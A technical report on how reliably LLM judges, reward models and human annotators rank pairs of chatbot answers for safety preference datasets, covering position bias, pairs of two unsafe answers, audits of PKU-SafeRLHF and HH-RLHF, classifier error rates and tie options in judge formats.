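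Feng and colleagues tested newer judges with a method called SAGE. They first ran 1,120 pairs in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts disagreed. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Since the judges could call a tie, guessing would make the verdicts disagree at most 67% of the time. Llama3-8B's rate is higher, so the order must have changed many of its verdicts.

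They then compared 13 judges on two larger sets. In the easier set, the answers to each question came from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, all six answers came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, similar to how developers usually collect training pairs. The table gives the share of pairs with mismatched verdicts for four of the judges.

| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model | Answers from one model, safety prompts only |
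|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 58.1% |

Every judge became much less consistent on the harder set. These rates combine order effects with chance, because each order got only one run at the default temperature. The safety column is also not a reliable test of pairs in which both answers are unsafe, because Gemini-2.5-Flash presumably refused many of the safety prompts.

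A judge may also reverse its verdict because it misses a real difference between the answers. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. GPT-4o-mini reversed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, where it was right only about two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time on JudgeBench and reversed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench. So when GPT-4o-mini reverses its verdict on a pair, a stronger judge may still find a clear winner.

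A judge with position bias as strong as that estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries can also choose by order even when one answer is clearly better. If a pair fails the swap test, a developer should therefore retest it with a stronger, less biased judge before treating the two answers as nearly equal.

### Why a stable verdict can still be wrong

Passing the test shows that the judge has a repeatable preference, but that preference may be for a polite tone, which stays with an answer when the order is swapped. Repeating the question more times would then only make the verdict look more reliable.

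Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments to GPT-4's prompt, which raised its consistency across answer orders from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same.

### Accuracy and the quality gap

Measuring how often verdicts are right requires reference labels. Zheng and colleagues used human votes and found that, excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

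Landesberg measured this for individual pairs of answers with GPT-5 as the judge. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and every answer had a reference score for quality. GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs and could call a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable". It called 3.9% of the pairs ties, so the format was close to forced choice. Its accuracy rose steadily from 66.3% on pairs with small gaps in reference score to 94.1% on pairs with large ones. If both answers are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that GPT-5 picked the better one are about 2 to 1 when the gap is small and about 16 to 1 when it is large.

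GPT-5 had also scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and in 59.8% of the pairs both answers got the same score. The reference scores still favoured one answer in 3,662 of these tied pairs. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Its separate scores took only about 20 different values, too few to show many real differences.

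This complicates Yagubyan's conclusion that judges often pick winners when their scores show no real difference. They do, but similar scores are weak evidence that two answers are equally good. Yagubyan had no reference labels, so the verdicts on those 29 pairs may have been more accurate than the scores suggest. A developer who discarded every pair with tied scores would lose many useful labels.

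Landesberg's figures also show that not every pair with a small gap gets a near-random label. The term fits only the pairs closest to equal. A label with a 66.3% chance of being right is weak but still informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, that accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the near-equal pair in the earlier examples. The 66.3% is also an average over all the pairs with small gaps, so accuracy could vary widely among them. If half the labels were right 80% of the time and the other half 52.5% of the time, the average would be the same, but only the second half would be near-random.

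These results may somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and GPT-5 got almost all of those right, which raises the overall accuracy and probably the figure for large gaps. The reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, and GPT-5 may share some of their biases. GPT-5 also compared chat answers for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and a judge that can rank those may be worse at ranking two harmful answers. However, Meta found a similar decline in the safety reward model for its Llama 2 chat models, which became less accurate as the human raters' preferences weakened.

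## How well people and models rank two harmful answers

A safety policy identifies which answers are forbidden but may not specify which breaches are worse, and a judge needs to know that to rank two forbidden answers. For *BeaverTails*, an earlier safety dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank every harmless answer above every harmful one. This rule settles any pair with one harmless and one harmful answer, but it gives no order for two harmful answers.

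### Why harm is hard to rank

Suppose a user wants the new address of a former partner who has cut off contact. Answer A is polite and warns that stalking is a crime, but explains how to get the address from people-search sites and mutual friends. Answer B insults the former partner and encourages the user, with no warning, but contains nothing the user could act on. Reasonable people could disagree about which answer is more harmful.

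One way to combine these considerations is to estimate the expected harm:

expected harm = probability of misuse × damage if misused

If answer A would do ten times as much damage as answer B, A is worse as long as users are more than a tenth as likely to misuse it as they are to misuse B. But annotators can only guess at these probabilities. *UtilityBench* (2026), which ranks outputs by the seriousness of their consequences, points out that judges must infer the outcomes from incomplete evidence and decide how much weight to give each one. Its human annotators often judged the same potential harm differently. As more of their judgments were combined, the resulting ranking moved closer to that of a group of LLM judges, so people and models seem to share some sense of what is worse. A dataset with only one label per pair doesn't benefit from this averaging.

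In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues sorted harm into 19 categories and three severity levels, which gives a partial ranking of harmful answers. This helps when one answer is at the lowest level and the other at the highest, but not with the two phishing answers from the start of the report, because they have the same categories and level.

### How judge prompts define harm

Developers often put their own definition of harm in the judge prompt. The prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) lists several kinds of harm without weighting them. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) has the judge compare how acceptable the answers are, and *HarmProfile* (2026) has the judge compare how much dangerous information the answers give. The thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* describes a harmless answer mainly by its tone.

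| Judge prompt | What makes an answer more harmful | What to do if the answers are equally harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *Tutoring Large Language Models* | Lack of empathy or respect, offensive or inflammatory language | Choose the more helpful answer |
| *Unifying Stable Optimization* | Offence, discrimination, help with dangerous or illegal acts, overconfident advice | Choose one anyway |
| *Curriculum-RLAIF* | Being less socially acceptable, less ethical or more offensive | Choose the "less unacceptable" answer |
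| *HarmProfile* | More specific and complete dangerous information | Call a tie |

For the request about the former partner, a judge that follows the *HarmProfile* prompt should call A more harmful, while one that follows the thesis prompt could easily call B more harmful. Both would be following their instructions correctly. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagreed strongly about what makes an answer safe even when they had the same detailed criteria.

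A small error in the prompt can also reverse a label. In *Unifying Stable Optimization*, the judge is told to choose the most harmful answer but has to complete the line "Preferred Response=". A judge that takes "preferred" in its usual sense will name the less harmful answer.

The thesis used its judge prompt to build training data for DPO and a related method. The prompt warns the judge that the question and the answers may be harmful, and tells it to "output a choice instead of 'I can't assist'". This is sensible, since a safety-trained judge might otherwise refuse to read the material. The last lines offer a code for a tie, but helpfulness decides between equally harmless answers, so the judge can declare a tie only if the answers are also equally helpful.

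The rule works well for two safe answers, where extra helpfulness does no harm. With harmful requests, the details that make an answer helpful often make it harmful too. *BeaverTails* gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine, where a thorough step-by-step answer would be both helpful and extremely harmful.

Suppose one of two harmful answers has slightly more usable detail, but the judge rates them equally harmful. Under the rule, it then picks the more detailed answer, which is the more harmful one. The judge would get every such pair wrong, while a coin flip would get half of them wrong. The phishing pair could produce this error. Its annotators labelled B as less harmful and A as more helpful, so a judge that rated the two equally harmful would choose A.

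### Meta's measurement on pairs of unsafe answers

The most direct evidence on pairs of unsafe answers comes from the data Meta collected in 2023 for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, and had to pick one. They also rated the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". For the safety data, Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe, and left out any pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one.

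Meta trained a reward model on these labels and tested how often it gave the higher score to the answer that the annotator had chosen. On the safety test set, its accuracy fell steadily as the annotators' preferences weakened:

| Annotator's preference | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% |
| Better | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% |
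| All pairs | 64.5% |

Meta also reported the results by the safety of the two answers:

| Safety of the answers | Share of the safety data | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

The reward model picked the annotator's choice in about 94% of pairs with one safe answer, but in only 59.9% of pairs where both answers were unsafe. Chance would be 50%, so the labels on both-unsafe pairs are not all near-random, though many of them could be.

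These results also suggest that recognizing unsafe answers is a different skill from ranking them. Meta compared two versions of the reward model, one trained with an extra objective that taught it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The objective raised the share of unsafe answers the model detected from 73.0% to 90.4%, but its accuracy on pairs where both answers were unsafe rose only from 59.5% to 59.9%.

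This evidence is about a reward model, not an LLM judge. Meta also tested GPT-4 as a judge, and it agreed with the annotators on 58.1% of the whole safety test set. If that set had the same proportions of each kind of pair as the training data, and GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 90% of the pairs with one safe and one harmful answer, then it agreed with them on only 51% of the rest. But Meta asked GPT-4 only to choose the best answer, without mentioning safety, so it may have been judging something else. GPT-4 is also much older than today's judges.

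Arbitrary choices by the annotators also lower all of these scores, because a reward model can't reliably predict them. Meta found that annotators agreed more often on pairs with a large difference. During the project, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply, which Meta attributes to its models improving until both answers were equally good.

### How often people agree

*BeaverTails* reports agreement both on whether an answer is safe and on which answer is safer. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled answers from one model, Alpaca-7B. They agreed on 81.7% of the safe/unsafe labels, but on only 60.9% of the harmlessness rankings and 62.4% of the helpfulness rankings. Random guesses would agree about half the time on either task, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

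The 60.9% agreement rate covers all pairs, not only those with two unsafe answers. Annotators could see a safety label for each answer and had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, so pairs with one of each should have raised the average. For example, if a fifth of the pairs were mixed in this way and annotators always agreed on those, they agreed on only 51% of the rest. Agreement on the rest could be higher than that, because annotators could dispute a safety label and might have ranked some mixed pairs differently.

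Low agreement between people also limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose that every pair has a correct ranking, and that annotators make independent errors at the same rate. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability r,

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.609

This gives r ≈ 0.73, so even a perfect judge would match a single annotator's label only 73% of the time. A judge that scores 60% against such labels may therefore be more than 60% accurate, but its score is still well below the 73% maximum.

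Specialists judging a narrow subject can agree much more closely. In the dataset that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used to test safety judges, outside experts labelled the pairs about child sexual abuse material, and two experts agreed on 97% of them. Some of those pairs may have been easy, for example because one answer refused and the other complied. Still, comparing answers for safety isn't always as hard as the *BeaverTails* figure suggests.

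### How consistent one person is

Different values might explain why people disagree with each other, but not why one person gives the same harm different ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this inconsistency in a dataset where people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

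In four other pairs, one request was clearly more harmful. People rated the less harmful request more than 15 points higher only 7.9% of the time. They therefore usually got the direction right when there was a difference, but often reported a large difference when there was none. If a developer turned these ratings into preference labels, some equal pairs would appear to show strong preferences, and a filter for weak preferences wouldn't remove them.

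The inconsistencies don't fully cancel out, because the more consistent raters rated harm 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests.

This study is only indirect evidence about both-unsafe pairs, because people rated requests rather than answers and rated them one at a time. Someone who saw the two reactor requests side by side would probably notice that they mean the same thing. But Ghafouri and colleagues cite older research in which people chose one option in a direct comparison and gave the other a higher rating, so a side-by-side format doesn't guarantee consistent judgments either.

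### When a preference is about something other than safety

The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* were choosing the better answer overall, which may explain why their choices often revealed little about safety. Their choices were least related to harmlessness. The chosen answer scored no higher than the other answer on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, though it scored lower in only 4.0%. In 19.8% of comparisons, it scored no higher on any of the safety criteria.

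The researchers measured how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness predicted them slightly better (0.588 on a measure of fit where higher is better) than accuracy and harmlessness (0.551). All the features together reached 0.731, so the two groups overlap considerably in what they predict. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere made almost no difference.

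The clinicians' preference for clearer and more complete answers is reasonable when both answers are equally safe. But it would be a problem with two phishing guides, where the more complete one is likely to be more dangerous. Most pairs in the study probably contained at least one acceptable answer, so the study doesn't measure how well clinicians rank two harmful ones.

### How closely LLM judges match people

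In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on a task close to ranking two harmful answers. They sent 984 prompts to three small models, which gave harmful answers about half the time or more. Pairs of students marked the harmless answers and ranked the rest from least to most harmful, with no ties allowed. The instructions listed five kinds of harm, including discrimination, leaked personal information and encouragement of illegal acts, but didn't explain how to weigh one against another.

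Three larger models then did the same task. The researchers compared the rankings using an overlap score from 0 to 1, which measures how closely two raters' top one, top two and top three answers match.

| Raters compared | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Students and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 |
| Students and GPT-4o | 0.57 |
| Students and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 |
| The three models with each other | 0.70 to 0.79 |

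The models agreed with each other more than with the students. On the 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the students about as well as the experts did (0.67 versus 0.66), but it agreed less with the experts (0.57).

These scores measure agreement between rankings, not accuracy. If the three parts of the score count equally, two random rankings of the same three answers would score 0.67 on average, because the full lists always contain the same answers. Raters can score below that when they disagree about which answers are harmful, and the students marked more answers as harmful than the models did. The scores therefore reflect disagreement about both whether an answer is harmful and which harmful answer is worse.

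In one example, the rankings differed for a prompt about how to rob someone. Llama 3.1 70B gave its worst rating to an answer that described only the setting for a robbery. The students and the other two models ranked that answer as less harmful than one with details such as how to approach the victim.

*StereoTales* (2026) also found that models agree with each other more than people do. It had people and 23 models rate the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations, and the models' ratings of a typical association were closer together than the people's. The models may apply a standard more consistently, or they may share the same biases.

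Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared 11 judges with trained annotators on 2,303 pairs. The judges agreed with the annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, but on no more than 59% of those about self-harm. Part of the disagreement may come from their different instructions. Judges had to call a tie if two answers were equally safe, while annotators were encouraged to choose the answer that was better written or otherwise of higher quality, unless the two were very similar. A judge and an annotator could therefore both follow their instructions and still disagree on a pair of equally harmful answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant don't report separate results for pairs in which both answers were unsafe.

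A judge's agreement with people also did not reliably predict whether it would ignore irrelevant features. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, at 71%, but in the test with added apologies it favoured the apologetic copies by 66 percentage points. Command R Plus almost completely ignored the apologies but had one of the two lowest agreement rates, at 62%. Safe answers often begin with an apology, so a judge that simply favours apologies can agree with people on many ordinary pairs.

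Other additions had smaller and less consistent effects. A fake source made most judges less favourable to an answer, by 48 points for Command R. Rewriting an answer to be longer made GPT-4 Turbo 25 points less favourable to it but made little difference to several other judges. In ordinary pairs, the order of the answers mattered more than any of these additions, shifting the win rate by up to 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku.

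Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried majority votes among several judges. Their best panel combined Command R Plus with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which had opposite position biases. It was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. The effect of apologies isn't surprising, because two of the three members favoured apologetic copies and could outvote Command R Plus. The panel agreed with people on 70% of pairs, about the same as the best single judges.

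A newer paper, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), tested two small judges on 2,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that includes many pairs of two unsafe answers, after removing ties. Qwen2.5-7B matched the human preference on 67.2% of pairs when it saw them in one order, and on 70.6% when the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 67.4% and 68.2%.

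The judges were then allowed to withhold uncertain verdicts, with the aim of keeping errors among the rest to at most 10%. The 7B judge could give a verdict on only 13.9% of pairs and the 14B judge on 20.0%. On the ordinary chat answers in MT-Bench, the same judges could give verdicts on 24.6% and 50.4% of pairs.

The two judges were unreliable on this dataset, but these results don't show that pairs of unsafe answers were the reason. The prompt listed qualities for the judges to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, but didn't mention harm. Badshah and colleagues report one accuracy figure for all pairs, whether or not both answers were unsafe. Researchers could repeat the test with a question about harm and use the dataset's safety flags to report accuracy separately for pairs in which both answers were unsafe.

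## Counting the pairs in which both answers are unsafe

A preference label doesn't record whether either answer is safe, so an audit of a safety dataset should start by classifying each answer on its own. The auditor writes a safety policy and has a person or a model use it to label each answer "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier needs to see the prompt, because "yes, that would work" can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. It shouldn't see the other answer or know which one the dataset marks as chosen. The auditor then counts the pairs in which both answers are safe, both are unsafe, only the chosen one is safe, or only the rejected one is safe.

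### What the four cells mean

| | Rejected answer safe | Rejected answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen answer safe** | Both safe: the label is about something else, such as helpfulness | Mixed: the label favours the safe answer |
| **Chosen answer unsafe** | Reversed: the label favours the unsafe answer | Both unsafe: the label says at most which answer is less harmful |

Most people expect safety data to contain only pairs from the top right cell. Reversed pairs also have one safe and one unsafe answer, but training on them rewards a model for complying with a harmful request. They can arise because a judge preferred the more helpful answer or because the auditor's classifier made a mistake.

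The both-unsafe cell gives a list of pairs to examine further, for example with the swap test. It doesn't count near-random labels, because one unsafe answer can be much worse than the other. Many of the pairs may be close, though. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a reading of such pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the two answers were hard to tell apart on safety. The same was true of pairs of safe answers. Some training methods use the cells directly. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that *Suan* describes, swaps the labels of reversed pairs and discards both-unsafe pairs.

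### The PiKacHHU audit

Kumar and colleagues did this kind of audit in 2026 to get clean data for DPO. They used 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini classified every answer as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The researchers kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, and named the resulting dataset PiKacHHU.

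In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini called 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected answers safe. Even if every one of those safe rejected answers belonged to a pair with an unsafe chosen answer, at least 80.1% of the pairs would still be both-unsafe. The share of pairs that survived the filter makes it possible to work out all four cells:

| Chosen / rejected | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
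|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe / safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |

The filter removed most of both datasets, for opposite reasons. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, mostly in pairs where the chosen answer was safe too. The combined dataset kept 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs.

Kumar and colleagues count only 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF as reversed, yet they describe its safety labels as effectively inverted. An auditor who believed that description might swap the labels, which would make the worse of two unsafe answers the "chosen" one in most pairs.

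### Why PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels give a lower figure

In the 2026 audit, GPT-4o-mini called about 90% of all answers unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF's own safe/unsafe flags, which human annotators set after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, mark far fewer answers as unsafe. Ji and colleagues tested several moderation tools against these flags. OpenAI's tool identified only 5% of the unsafe answers and called almost none of the safe ones unsafe, yet it matched the flags 53% of the time, so about half of the test answers must have been flagged "safe".

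The difference in policy probably doesn't explain this. Ji and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it is harmless in all 19 of their categories, which include copyright and environmental damage. The audit's written policy was narrower, so GPT-4o-mini should have flagged fewer answers. Its errors don't easily explain the result either. Kumar and colleagues compared it with human labels on 200 answers, and 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe answers that it called safe.

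The choice of pairs is a more likely cause. The public release has about 83,400 rows, according to *Towards Safety Alignment of Text2Video Generation*, a web page from its publisher, PKU-Alignment, so the audit covered only about half of it. Kumar and colleagues don't say which half. They may have started from the pairs in which the dataset's own flags mark at least one answer as unsafe. If 47% of all answers in the release are flagged unsafe, and 43,452 pairs contain at least one of them, then both answers are flagged unsafe in 80% of those pairs, close to the 81.9% in the audit.

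This is only a guess, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. Starting from 45% would give 73%, and starting from 50% would give 92%. If the guess is right, both answers are unsafe in about 43% of the pairs in the whole release, rather than 82%. Anyone with the dataset can check this by cross-tabulating its flags.

### The 2024 audit of HH-RLHF

Two years earlier, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, had audited HH-RLHF by hand. They looked only at the harmless split, for which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers. They read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that the crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups:

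| Preferred conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

Chehbouni and colleagues didn't classify the rejected answers, but the crowdworkers had judged them more harmful, so most of the 43.7% were probably pairs in which both answers were unsafe.

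In 2026, GPT-4o-mini called 6.6% of the chosen answers unsafe. This figure is much lower largely because it covers a different selection of pairs. The harmless split is only about 27% of HH-RLHF, and the rest is ordinary requests for help. If the single-turn pairs have the same mix, and no chosen answer to an ordinary request is harmful, a rate of 43.7% in the harmless split gives about 12% overall. The remaining gap may come partly from leaving out longer conversations, which often continued from the more harmful of two answers, and partly from GPT-4o-mini's tendency to miss harm.

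A two-way classification would also count unhelpful answers as "safe". It would label 56.3% of the preferred conversations safe, but only about a fifth of those contain a proper refusal or explanation. The chosen answer in a mixed pair can therefore be nonsense.

### How classification errors distort the count

A hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs can illustrate the effect of classification errors. It has the same proportions as Meta's Llama 2 safety data: 1,800 pairs are mixed, 4,700 have two safe answers and 3,500 have two unsafe answers. The chosen answer is the safe one in every mixed pair. The classifier is assumed to get each answer wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other answer in the pair.

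A pair of two safe answers looks mixed if the classifier gets exactly one of them wrong. The probability of this is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The same holds for a pair of two unsafe answers. A mixed pair still looks mixed if the classifier gets both answers right or both wrong, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The expected counts, rounded to whole pairs, are:

| True type | Looks mixed | Looks both safe | Looks both unsafe |
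|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 mixed | 1,629 | 86 | 86 |
| 4,700 both safe | 447 | 4,242 | 12 |
| 3,500 both unsafe | 333 | 9 | 3,159 |
| **All 10,000** | **2,408** | **4,336** | **3,256** |

The classifier labels 95% of the answers correctly, but about a third of the pairs it labels as mixed (779 of 2,408) are not mixed. Mixed pairs are the smallest group, so mislabeling even a small share of the other 8,200 pairs adds many false ones relative to the group's size. The count of both-unsafe pairs is much more accurate. It is 7% too low, and 97% of the pairs in it are correct.

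The count of reversed pairs is the most misleading. The example contains none, but the classifier would report about 394, because half of the errors on the other pairs make the chosen answer look unsafe and the rejected one safe. The 1.8% of HH-RLHF pairs labeled as reversed could also be mostly errors. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged just 2% of safe answers, the pairs of two safe answers alone would produce about that many.

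Errors on the two answers may not be independent. A classifier that misapplies the policy on a topic may get both answers to a prompt wrong, which would label a both-unsafe pair as safe rather than mixed. Fewer pairs would then be mislabeled as mixed, but the audit would miss more both-unsafe pairs.

### Checking the classifier by hand

An error rate of 5% is optimistic. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of 17 existing safety classifiers and LLM judges with the labels of several datasets. The tools' accuracy ranged from 47% to 93% on 180 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and from 18% to 80% on 180 from BeaverTails. Some of the mismatches come from differences in policy rather than mistakes, but an auditor who used the wrong policy would still misclassify pairs.

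Disagreement between models suggests a similar error rate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of LLM annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of BeaverTails samples. If both models in a pair make independent errors at the same rate, that rate is between 5% and 11%. The true rate could be higher, because errors that both models share don't cause disagreement. At a 10% error rate, the running example would have 2,952 pairs that appear mixed, and half of them would be misclassified.

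An auditor therefore needs to check a sample of the classifier's labels by hand. If the sample gives an error rate e, then the chance of exactly one error in a pair is k = 2e(1 − e), and the true share of mixed pairs is

(apparent share − k) / (1 − 2k)

In the example, k = 0.095, and (0.2408 − 0.095) / 0.81 recovers the true 18%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally common in safe and unsafe answers. It corrects only the total and can't identify which pairs were misfiled, so an auditor who wants to use the mixed pairs for training should check more of them by hand.

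An error rate estimated from a small sample is very uncertain. With 14 errors in a random sample of 200 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%, so between about a quarter and half of the apparently mixed pairs in the running example would be misclassified.

The check by Kumar and colleagues is a useful example, although it has limits. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers, 100 that GPT-4o-mini had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe, without seeing the automated labels. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93% of the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 on only 82%, so a newer model doesn't necessarily match the auditor's policy better. Of the 100 answers GPT-4o-mini called safe, 13 were unsafe, while only one of the 100 it called unsafe was safe. A single error rate would have hidden this difference.

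However, these answers came from the researchers' own models responding to safety benchmark prompts, not from PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of output, so the sample should come from the dataset being audited.

### Borderline answers

Some answers are hard to classify because the policy doesn't clearly settle them. In an HH-RLHF example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?", and the rejected one is a refusal. The chosen answer sounds willing to help but reveals nothing, so one classifier could reasonably call the pair reversed and another could call both answers safe.

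Whether an answer counts as unsafe can also depend on the policy. *CourtGuard* describes an answer that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The original dataset labels the answer safe, but it breaks a policy against presenting false information as fact. Mild harm seems especially hard to recognize. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier to predict severity, and it correctly identified 85% of the answers with moderate harm but only 47% of those with minor harm.

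A mixed pair doesn't always have a large quality gap. If two almost identical answers fall just on either side of the line between safe and unsafe, the pair counts as mixed even though the answers are nearly equal. Suleymanov and colleagues use a third verdict, "borderline", for answers with a middling total on two scales of risk. An auditor can do the same and count pairs with a borderline answer separately, instead of assuming that the "safe" one is clearly better.

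### Whether separate labels are more reliable than comparisons

In BeaverTails, annotators agreed much more often on whether an answer was safe than on which of two answers was safer. Ji and colleagues also report that 55.4% of the answers were unsafe, which makes it possible to correct the agreement rates for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the safe/unsafe labels score about 0.63 and the harmlessness rankings about 0.22.

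Separate ratings don't have this advantage for every question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two people judging each pair. They rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and at another time they compared the two answers and said how much better one was, or that they had no preference. Their agreement, corrected for chance and for the size of the differences, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons.

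Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in their instructions and didn't ask about safety separately. A written policy gives annotators a fixed standard to apply, which may be why the safe/unsafe labels in BeaverTails did much better than the rankings. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results are therefore weak evidence against separate safety labels, but they count against assuming that any separate rating is better than a comparison.

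Annotators also disagreed on different pairs when rating answers than when comparing them. Dsouza and Kovatchev listed the items with strong disagreement in each format, and the two lists had an overlap score of only 0.25 out of 1. Even the same person's ratings and direct comparison gave the same verdict on a pair only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. An auditor who has found the pairs with unstable comparisons therefore can't assume that the remaining answers are easy to classify as safe or unsafe, and should include stable pairs in the hand-checked sample.

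## Letting the judge declare a tie

A judge that is allowed to answer "tie" can report that two phishing guides are equally harmful, so neither guide goes into the "chosen" field. Whether this works depends on what other options the format offers and whether the judge uses the tie option when it should.

### Four response formats

The table shows how a judge that sees almost no difference between the two phishing answers might reply in four common formats.

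| Format | Reply | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | "B" | That the judge saw almost no difference, and that both answers are unsafe |
| A, B or tie | "Tie" | That both answers are unsafe |
| A, B, both good or both bad | "Both bad" | Whether one answer is worse than the other |
| Graded scale | "B is slightly better" | That both answers are unsafe |

The graded scale Meta used for Llama 2 had no midpoint, but its lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", marked the weakest labels. Such grades make the data easy to filter later. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that, for Llama 3, Meta ran DPO only on pairs whose chosen answer was "better" or "significantly better".

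"Both bad" records more than "tie" because it describes the answers as well as the comparison. A pair of polite refusals and a pair of phishing guides can each get a "tie", but only the guides should get "both bad", so that a developer knows not to train a model towards either guide. BigCodeArena, where people compare code written by models, offers "Tie" and "Both Bad" as separate votes. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) discards both kinds of vote when estimating which model people prefer.

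A judge offered "both bad" as an option has to choose between that and naming the less harmful answer. If answer A plans an armed overthrow and answer B plans demonstrations stirred up with fake accounts, the judge could correctly reply either "B" or "both bad", but "B" omits that both answers are harmful, and "both bad" omits that B is less harmful. Asking separately whether each answer is safe and which one is less harmful, with a tie allowed on the second question, avoids this problem. An auditor sorting pairs into safe and unsafe asks the first question too.

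### When a reversed verdict counts as a tie

Some pipelines derive ties from the swap test. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and call the pair a tie if the verdict changes.

Such a tie doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are close. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared pairs of search results in which people had already graded one passage as more relevant than the other. The rule still produced ties on about 24% to over 45% of the pairs, depending on the judge, and the rate rose as the two grades got closer. The judges rarely preferred the worse passage in both orders, so most of their errors were failures to tell the passages apart.

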